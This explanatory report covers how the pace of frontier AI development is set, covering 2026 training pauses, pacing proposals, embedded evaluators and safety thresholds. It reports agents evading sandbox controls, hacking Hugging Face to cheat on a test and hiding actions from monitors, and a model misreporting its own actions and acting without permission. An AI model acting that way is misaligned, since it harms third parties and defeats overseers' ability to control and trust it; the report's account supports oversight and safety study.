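# Who decides the pace of AI development: safety tests, democratic consent or institutions' capacity to adapt

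## What the pace of AI development means and what sets it today

The pace of AI development is the speed at which frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, become more capable. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and each mostly chooses its own speed. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) belonging to OpenAI broke into another company's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted parts of their training, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down. President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. People who want a slower pace disagree about whether it should depend on safety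 test results, public consent or how fast institutions can adapt.

### Capability, release and adoption

The word "pace" covers three processes that can speed up or slow down independently. Capability growth is the improvement of the best models, including those used only inside the company that built them. Release is when a company lets customers use a model. Adoption is the spread of released systems into firms, public services and daily life. Strictly, the pace of development refers only to capability growth.

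Anthropic's second half of 2026 shows how far AI development can run ahead of public release. The company finished training three new models between July and October, and according to The Indian Express, all three were still unreleased in early November. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. The internal models made that argument untenable, because they showed that capability was growing faster.

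A few weeks later, Anthropic did the opposite. It put off training its next model but announced two new products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Adoption continued throughout, since customers can keep taking up existing models while the developer holds back new ones. In the third quarter, Anthropic stopped some of its training for several weeks, yet its revenue grew by 45% to $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Revenue is a rough measure of adoption, because it also depends on prices.

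### How companies build a frontier model

Work on a frontier model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection of examples. Amodei has said this stage takes months and uses tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or automatic graders score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The company and outside groups then test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and the company decides whether to release it, to whom, and with which restrictions.

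Staff at an AI company can use a new model well before customers can, and much of that use goes into building the next model. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The loop is "full" when no human takes part. In June 2026, Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control over AI systems. By then, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, according to the company's own account, reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. Writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic added that full self-improvement was "not inevitable". In October, Anthropic acknowledged to investors in its share-sale filing that new models could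 develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

### What sets the pace now

The best outside measurement of capability growth comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They found that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining points on a combined benchmark index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the index rises roughly as much in one year as it used to in two, but this does not mean that the models became twice as useful.

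The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Readers cannot retrace the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster.

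Capital and compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run models, still set the underlying pace. Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing capacity, on thezvi's reading of the filing. That total covers future payments and gives little indication of spending in any one year. According to the same commentary, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in all and still had $131 billion of it on hand. The recent change has been in labour. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they tentatively credited about 80% of it to help from AI. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so it deserves much less weight than the benchmark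 trend.

Competition discourages companies from slowing down. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months, according to Amodei's estimate, reported by Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A company that waits three months can therefore lose its place. Anthropic told investors in its filing that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors.

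Under those pressures, managers still decide when to start a training run, how many researchers to assign to safety, whether staff may use a new model, and when to sell it. In 2026 several of them chose to slow down.

### From the July attack to the November delay

An incident during a safety test in July changed the debate. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on several models, with weaker safeguards than its customers' products have, to find out what the models could do. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, shared information through unauthorised channels, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were largely trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next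 day.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" because capable agents had worked together to take dangerous actions that no human directed. The company's account of its own supervision matters at least as much for the question of pace. An internal team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn how significant it was. OpenAI had monitored many of its training runs, but not these evaluations. It later estimated that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

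Also in July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the automation of AI research. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They saw a real risk that capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and wrote that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing progress across the industry, but it did not call for anyone to slow down yet.

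OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold after that, while smaller training runs continued. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident in July and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that its own rules class as "Critical". It began releasing the model in September as GPT-6 Astra. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the July incident independently, but the announcement named no outsider who had confirmed the pause or judged whether two weeks was enough.

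Two weeks later Anthropic revealed that it too had paused, halting training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and let each team return only after it met set security criteria. The public learned of the pause and the criteria from Anthropic's own blog.

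In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build AI, and that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that a group of agents with the same bad behaviour and greater abilities could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. METR's November estimate supports the claim of acceleration, at least at Anthropic. The fear about the internet is a judgement about models that did not yet exist.

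He also answered the objection that people had proposed pauses since 2023 and the industry had carried on without catastrophe. Earlier models, he argued, were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so extra time would have helped little. Current models are worth studying, he said, because they can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, and an extra year or two before models reach the critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted to pace development without halting it. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's; that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits; and that governments seek a wider agreement, including with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting embedded evaluators.

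OpenAI's second pause began eight days after the essay. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI suspended training and internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* recounts. Outsiders had a partial view this time. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the repairs, according to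 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and OpenAI alone decided to restart.

No accident prompted Anthropic's next step. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and make its behaviour more reliable. He said he would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period, during which it will not use a new frontier model to develop more capable successors, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Smaller research projects continued.

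Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, asks how outsiders could know that this delay took place. It observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. The post concedes that some delay probably did occur, because Anthropic had already told prospective shareholders in October of a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The embedded evaluators might eventually provide a better check. They have started work, but thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complains that companies have not given them the full employee-like access the companies promised.

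Others think this whole approach is too timid. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply for the forecasting group AI Futures Project on 1 December, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. People who favour slowing down still disagree widely about how long it should last, from six weeks to many years.

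### Three candidate rules and their four parts

A pacing rule sets how fast development may go. It needs a measurement, a standard to compare it with, someone to apply the standard, and a way to slow development. OpenAI's August pause had all four. The company measured Astra's hacking ability against the "Critical" level in its own written framework, and its managers decided to halt certain training runs. Critics could object that the same company wrote the standard, took the measurement and made the decision.

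The safety rule allows development to advance when tests show that the next step is acceptably safe. Of the three rules, it is the closest to what companies already do. Amodei's September proposal is a version of it, with outside evaluators to confirm that a company has taken adequate time over its safeguards. The rule relies on evaluations of what a model can do and how it behaves. Setting the standard is harder, because somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable, and for whom. Testing can also create risk, as it did in the July attack, when it put the agents in a position to do harm.

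Under the consent rule, AI development advances when the public, or bodies answerable to it, have authorised it. OpenAI endorsed something like this in June, when it argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The case for the rule is that even an accurate safety test leaves open who may accept a risk on behalf of everyone else. Applying the rule requires a measure of public will, which opinion polls, elections and legislatures capture in different ways, and a decision-maker whom citizens can remove or overrule.

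The capacity rule ties the pace of development to absorptive capacity, the rate at which institutions can adjust to new AI capabilities without serious loss of function. Courts, schools, regulators and employers all need time to change how they work, and even a model that passes every laboratory safety test can arrive too soon for them to cope. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's tree who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, warned in her comment on the employees' letter that AI may progress far more quickly than societies and states can adapt. No standard index of absorptive capacity exists. It is also unclear whether the right approach would be to slow the development of models or only their release and adoption, which are what institutions mostly have to absorb.

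## Tools for slowing development and what each one slows

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out four ways the US government could slow AI development: a temporary pause on improving frontier models, minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, a nine-month lag on the models that companies may use for AI research, and a cap on the risk that each company may create. Lifland and Halstead's group, the AI Futures Project, published the proposals in August, a week after the employees' open letter. The group developed them in about a week and called them tentative. It would begin with the pause, which is the simplest, and would use either the compute shares or the lag, but not both.

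In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) turned the four options into precise rules and added two variants. In this scheme, a company divides its compute among serving customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models stronger.

| Rule | What the company must do | What an inspector must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, customers only | Use all compute to serve customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
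| Pause with safety research | Stop dedicated capability research and give its compute to safety research | That capability research has stopped and that the safety compute really does safety research |
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares for customers and for safety research | How the company classifies its compute, and the safety research it publishes |
| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety research and leave capability research alone | How the company classifies its compute, and the safety research it publishes |
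| Research-model lag | Do capability research only with models from a set number of months earlier | Which model capability research uses |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the monthly chance of catastrophe under a limit, slowing down just enough to do so | The chance of catastrophe, as outside assessors judge it |

### Pausing frontier training

A full pause stops capability growth directly and leaves companies free to sell the models they already have. Lifland and colleagues would also apply it to models that a company uses only internally. They suggest that one way to enforce the pause is to make companies spend all their compute on inference (running finished models) for customers. Inspectors would then look for any training, which is easier than judging what a training run is for. A pause that permits safety research is harder to check, because some research can make models both safer and more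 capable. One example is a better method for finding faults in a training run.

The pauses of 2026 were much narrower. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered only part of its reinforcement learning, and the company used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Anthropic's delay until January covers only one model's pretraining. When a company stops one kind of training, it can move chips and researchers to another, so a partial pause may slow capability growth by less than its length suggests.

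Even a complete pause can lose much of its effect after it ends. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months whether or not it is training anything. A company that starts a year late has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original schedule with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. If it still uses half, it makes up some of the lost time. If research speed doubles whenever research compute quadruples, Gan's equations imply that a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month development period delays the end by only about five months. To keep the full 12-month delay, a regulator would also have to limit research compute after the pause.

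### Minimum shares of compute

Compute floors reserve minimum shares of a company's compute for other uses, so capability research can continue but with fewer chips. In an example from Lifland and colleagues, a company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. In Gan's scenario, an unregulated company uses 50% for capability research, so the floors would cut that compute to a tenth. If quadrupling research compute doubles research speed, capability research would run at about a third of its former speed, at least initially.

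This tool slows capability growth while encouraging adoption, because companies have to find customers for most of their compute. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a conditional version. Once automated AI research passes a threshold for severe risk, the government would give companies incentives to move compute and staff either to customers and new applications or to work that makes further automation safer. Mynavi News reported that Anthropic recently moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others.

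The obvious way for a company to get around a minimum safety share is to label capability research as safety research. To avoid arguments about labels, Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company has less reason to count valuable capability research as safety research if its competitors can read the results. Third-party auditors with extensive internal access would check the allocation.

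The customer share also needs a careful definition, because companies run models during training too, such as when a model attempts tasks in reinforcement learning. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that growing use of compute for inference will affect AI governance differently depending on whether the inference serves outside users or is part of training. Lifland and colleagues therefore count only inference for external customers.

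A fixed percentage also becomes less restrictive as total compute grows. If compute doubles every six months, a company whose research share is cut from 50% to 5% would regain all the research compute it lost after 20 months, though it would still be slower than without the rule. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure frontier capabilities, partly with private benchmarks that are harder to game, and to adjust the floors accordingly.

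Gan's safety floor provides more compute for safety research without slowing development. It takes that compute from customers and leaves capability research untouched, so models improve as fast as before.

### Waiting periods and lags on research models

A waiting period bars developers from using a finished model to help build the next one for a fixed time. It is meant to slow the feedback loop in which each new model speeds up work on its successor. Researchers can keep working with older models during that time, and they can study the new model before it helps develop another.

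Anthropic is trialling a 14-day wait that starts when it finishes training each model that advances the frontier, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Work on safety and security is exempt if the company has first judged the model safe for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days for models that are substantially more capable than their predecessors, which the responsible authority could extend, Mynavi News reported. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. Amodei defends the shorter wait on the grounds that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

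The AI Futures Project's lag works in the same way but lasts much longer. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Lifland and colleagues call nine months a best guess. They think the lag would also delay when AI systems become able to sabotage AI research or train their successors to serve the systems' own goals.

Anthropic's recent models show how much the length of the delay matters. The Indian Express reported that three unreleased models Anthropic finished between July and October were behind the acceleration METR found. Under a nine-month delay, none of them could have helped with capability research in 2026. A 90-day delay would have allowed the July model to be used in October, and a 14-day delay would have allowed it by mid-August.

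Suppose a new generation of models needs 180 units of research. Researchers complete 1 unit a day with the old model and 1.5 with the new one.

- Without a wait, they use the new model throughout and finish in 120 days.
- With a 75-day wait, they complete 75 units with the old model and the other 105 in 70 days with the new one. The total is 145 days, about 21% longer.
- If the new model supports only 1.1 units a day, the work takes about 164 days without the wait and 170 with it, an increase of about 4%.

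If the wait ends before the research does, the extra time equals the length of the wait multiplied by (1 − 1/*r*), where *r* is the new model's research speed divided by the old one's. A waiting period therefore causes a longer delay as AI does more of the research and each new model speeds it up more. When the new model supports 1.5 units of research a day, Anthropic's 14-day wait would add less than five days, or about 4%. A nine-month lag would outlast the whole project, so the new model would contribute nothing to its immediate successor and the work would take at least 180 days.

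Nobody has a reliable value for *r*. Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity gains doubled within a few months, but METR considered them very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Individual gains also do not carry over fully to the company, because experiments still need chips and people still have to make decisions.

To check compliance, an inspector would need records of which model each team used and for what. The limits of the exemption for safety work are unclear, since a model fixing a security flaw in the training software may also make the software faster. A company could avoid the rule by leaving a model officially unfinished while staff use an early version, or by dividing a large improvement into several small ones that each fall short of "substantially more capable". Even if the company follows the rule exactly,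 its researchers could spend the wait preparing experiments for the new model to run on the first permitted day.

### Holding back release

When a company holds back a new model, its researchers can still use it but customers cannot, which slows release and, later, adoption. Outsiders can easily check whether a company is keeping to a hold on general release by seeing whether the product is on sale. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI did this in September, when it dropped plans to launch Astra's successor, which had done worse in safety tests.

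A hold on release can reduce misuse and give institutions time to prepare, but it does little to slow capability growth, as Anthropic's three unreleased models show. It might even speed up development if the company gives its researchers the chips that would have served customers. Restricting a model's use inside the company, by contrast, limits how much the model can contribute to research. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic had also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model.

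### Licences and ceilings

Under a licensing system, a company would need permission before each training run above a certain size. This would slow capability growth if the authority refused permission, attached conditions or took a long time to decide. If it approved every application quickly, companies would lose only the time they spent on paperwork. The authority could also send inspectors to test a model during training and stop the run if they found a danger, though the company could appeal. Amodei's outline is similar in that it would let an authority block training, but a company could start its run without permission unless the authority stepped in.

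Large training runs are hard to hide. Gan cites earlier research showing that outsiders can detect and monitor compute and can tell training from inference. Choosing the size that triggers a licence is harder, because a company could split its work into smaller runs, and better algorithms can produce the same capability with less compute. Companies can also improve a model's answers by using more compute for each one, which a limit on training would not cover.

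Other proposals limit the outcome and leave the company to decide how to comply. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that developers agree on a shared capability ceiling and stay below it until they can monitor their models better. One of his measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Exame notes that companies' figures are hard to compare because they use different data, and that training after the pretraining stage can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at that stage. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

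The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term option is a limit on risk. In its example, each company must keep existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction, below 1% a month. A constant risk at that limit adds up to about 11% over a year. Companies could choose the cheapest way to comply, and Lifland and colleagues think this would encourage them to agree on safer algorithms even if those were ten times less efficient. A risk limit is harder to check than a limit on chips, because inspectors have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are subjective, and that an incompetent or malicious government could therefore misuse this option more easily than the others.

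### Embedded evaluators

All these tools except a hold on general release depend on information from inside the company. Embedded evaluators are one way to get it. They can check whether a company is pausing, waiting or dividing its compute as promised, though they do not slow development themselves.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic compares them to the bank examiners whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks to find risks before they harm the public. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed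 in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, study a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

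Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, whereas large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and procedures developed over decades. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, while AI companies choose their own evaluators. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free use of their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes. It also depends on the companies to keep giving it access.

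At OpenAI, evaluators have much less freedom. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and two months later the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI calls this a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators can see some of what its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. It also reported that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

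The assignments are also short and specific. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests, and METR's first task covers misbehaviour in a single large reinforcement-learning run. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four organisations is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the job that matters most for enforcing a pause or waiting period.

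OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. METR's position at Anthropic is better suited to checking the 14-day wait, because METR's staff can use internal tools and talk to employees much as colleagues would. Neither company has announced that an outsider will verify how it divides its compute or which models its researchers use.

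## Safety thresholds: how test results permit or stop the next step

A safety threshold is a level of capability or risk beyond which development or release may continue only with stated safeguards. Under the safety rule, a company can go ahead unless its model could do serious harm, in which case the company has to wait until its protections match the danger.

The case for a safety threshold is that it slows development only where there is danger. The AI Futures Project's nine-month lag would keep a harmless model out of AI research for as long as a dangerous one, while a threshold would not delay the harmless model. Companies also have a reason to fund safety research, because better safeguards end the wait sooner, and nobody has to guess in advance how many months that work will take.

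The flexibility of safety thresholds is a drawback for anyone who wants a guaranteed slowdown. A company that can build adequate safeguards in three weeks has to wait only that long, and it won't wait at all if its tests miss a dangerous capability.

### From a named danger to a decision

Company frameworks use different vocabulary but follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The company names a capability that could cause severe harm. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.
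2. It sets a threshold, usually by describing what a model at that level could do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.
3. Its staff test the model, sometimes with outside experts, and often with weakened safeguards and added tools.
4. They compare the results with the threshold. The results are often ambiguous, so a company may act as if a model has crossed the threshold when it cannot rule that out.
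5. The company adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what it does, restrict who may use it and protect its weights from theft.
6. Managers decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue.

Requiring that a risk be measurable leaves out risks that developers don't yet know how to test for. In 2025 OpenAI tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It put others, including long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, in a separate research category while it worked out how to test for them. Fifteen months later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted in ways that resembled both.

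### How the thresholds have changed since 2023

METR first proposed this kind of policy, as OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic adopted its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities.

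OpenAI followed in December 2023 with four grades of risk, from low to critical. It said it would not release a model still graded "high" after safeguards, and would stop developing one still graded "critical". *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed the separate thresholds for release and further training. It also warned that a small team of testers cannot find everything that internet users will find after release, so a company should set its thresholds with some margin.

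Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its "critical capability levels" mark the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions.

The three companies set very different thresholds for the danger that matters most to the pace of development, AI that does AI research.

| Company and version | What a model at the threshold can do |
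|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Significantly accelerate AI research at a leading laboratory if widely used |
| OpenAI, 2025 ("Critical") | Fully automate AI research, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by several months in which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

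A model could cross Anthropic's threshold and still be far below OpenAI's. METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, which would also fall well short of fivefold, although METR used a different measure and baseline.

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework reduced the capability grades to two. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development. The revision moved persuasion out of the framework and into OpenAI's ordinary usage rules, while Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its own framework that year. The two companies had much the same technology but disagreed about whether this danger needed a threshold.

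Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI would use the same reasoning for Astra.

### GPT-6 Astra, step by step

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can find "zero-days" (security flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when a user gives it only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

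On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments. Before it had a firm answer, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

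OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. It described detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the small unit of text that a model reads and writes) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

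In further tests by OpenAI, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests, experts had it try to attack a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

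On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. The company said its safeguards had to protect against both people using Astra for attacks and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody authorised.

To test for misuse, OpenAI gave Astra requests designed to trick it into providing forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and added security systems that a model might be tempted to attack instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra did so in none.

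OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it began releasing Astra that month. The decision to release came 25 days after OpenAI's "cannot rule out" assessment. OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Because of the threshold, OpenAI halted work, paid for monitoring and held back a valuable feature. But the rule defined the danger much more exactly than the remedy. OpenAI published a definition of Critical that outsiders can compare with the test results, but no refusal rate that Astra had to reach. Astra failed to refuse about one in 12 of the trick requests, and OpenAI relied on its own judgement that the refusals and its other layers of protection were together enough. Such tests may also fail to predict how a model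 behaves outside the laboratory.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, later in September because of how it behaved. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less honest with users about which actions it had taken and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission. She said it also sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

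OpenAI's capability thresholds would not have caught this decline in honesty, because High and Critical describe what a model can do, and a model can become less honest without becoming more capable. OpenAI released Astra, a more powerful model, with added protections, but it abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and planned to train the same base model with more reinforcement learning for future versions.

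OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is only limited evidence of restraint, because the company also had a commercial reason to do so. An assistant that misreports its own actions is a poor product, and Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI held back a model that customers liked but safety staff distrusted.

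### Safety cases before training continues

With thresholds, a company can usually continue until tests find a danger. A safety case reverses the burden of proof by requiring the company to show, in a structured argument backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe before taking it. Aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes several arguments that an AI company could make. The company could argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. This argument is implicit in existing frameworks when a model stays below a threshold. For a more dangerous model, the company could argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. Once Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous in cybersecurity,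 so it had to rely on safeguards and the model's good behaviour.

On 29 September, OpenAI proposed practices for reinforcement learning that would provide evidence for such an argument. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating and have agents repeatedly try to break out of the training environment so that engineers could fix the gaps. Monitors would automatically pause a run when they detected serious misbehaviour. Developers would also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels of this awareness at which work must stop. They would keep records of agents' actions that nobody, including the agents, could alter.

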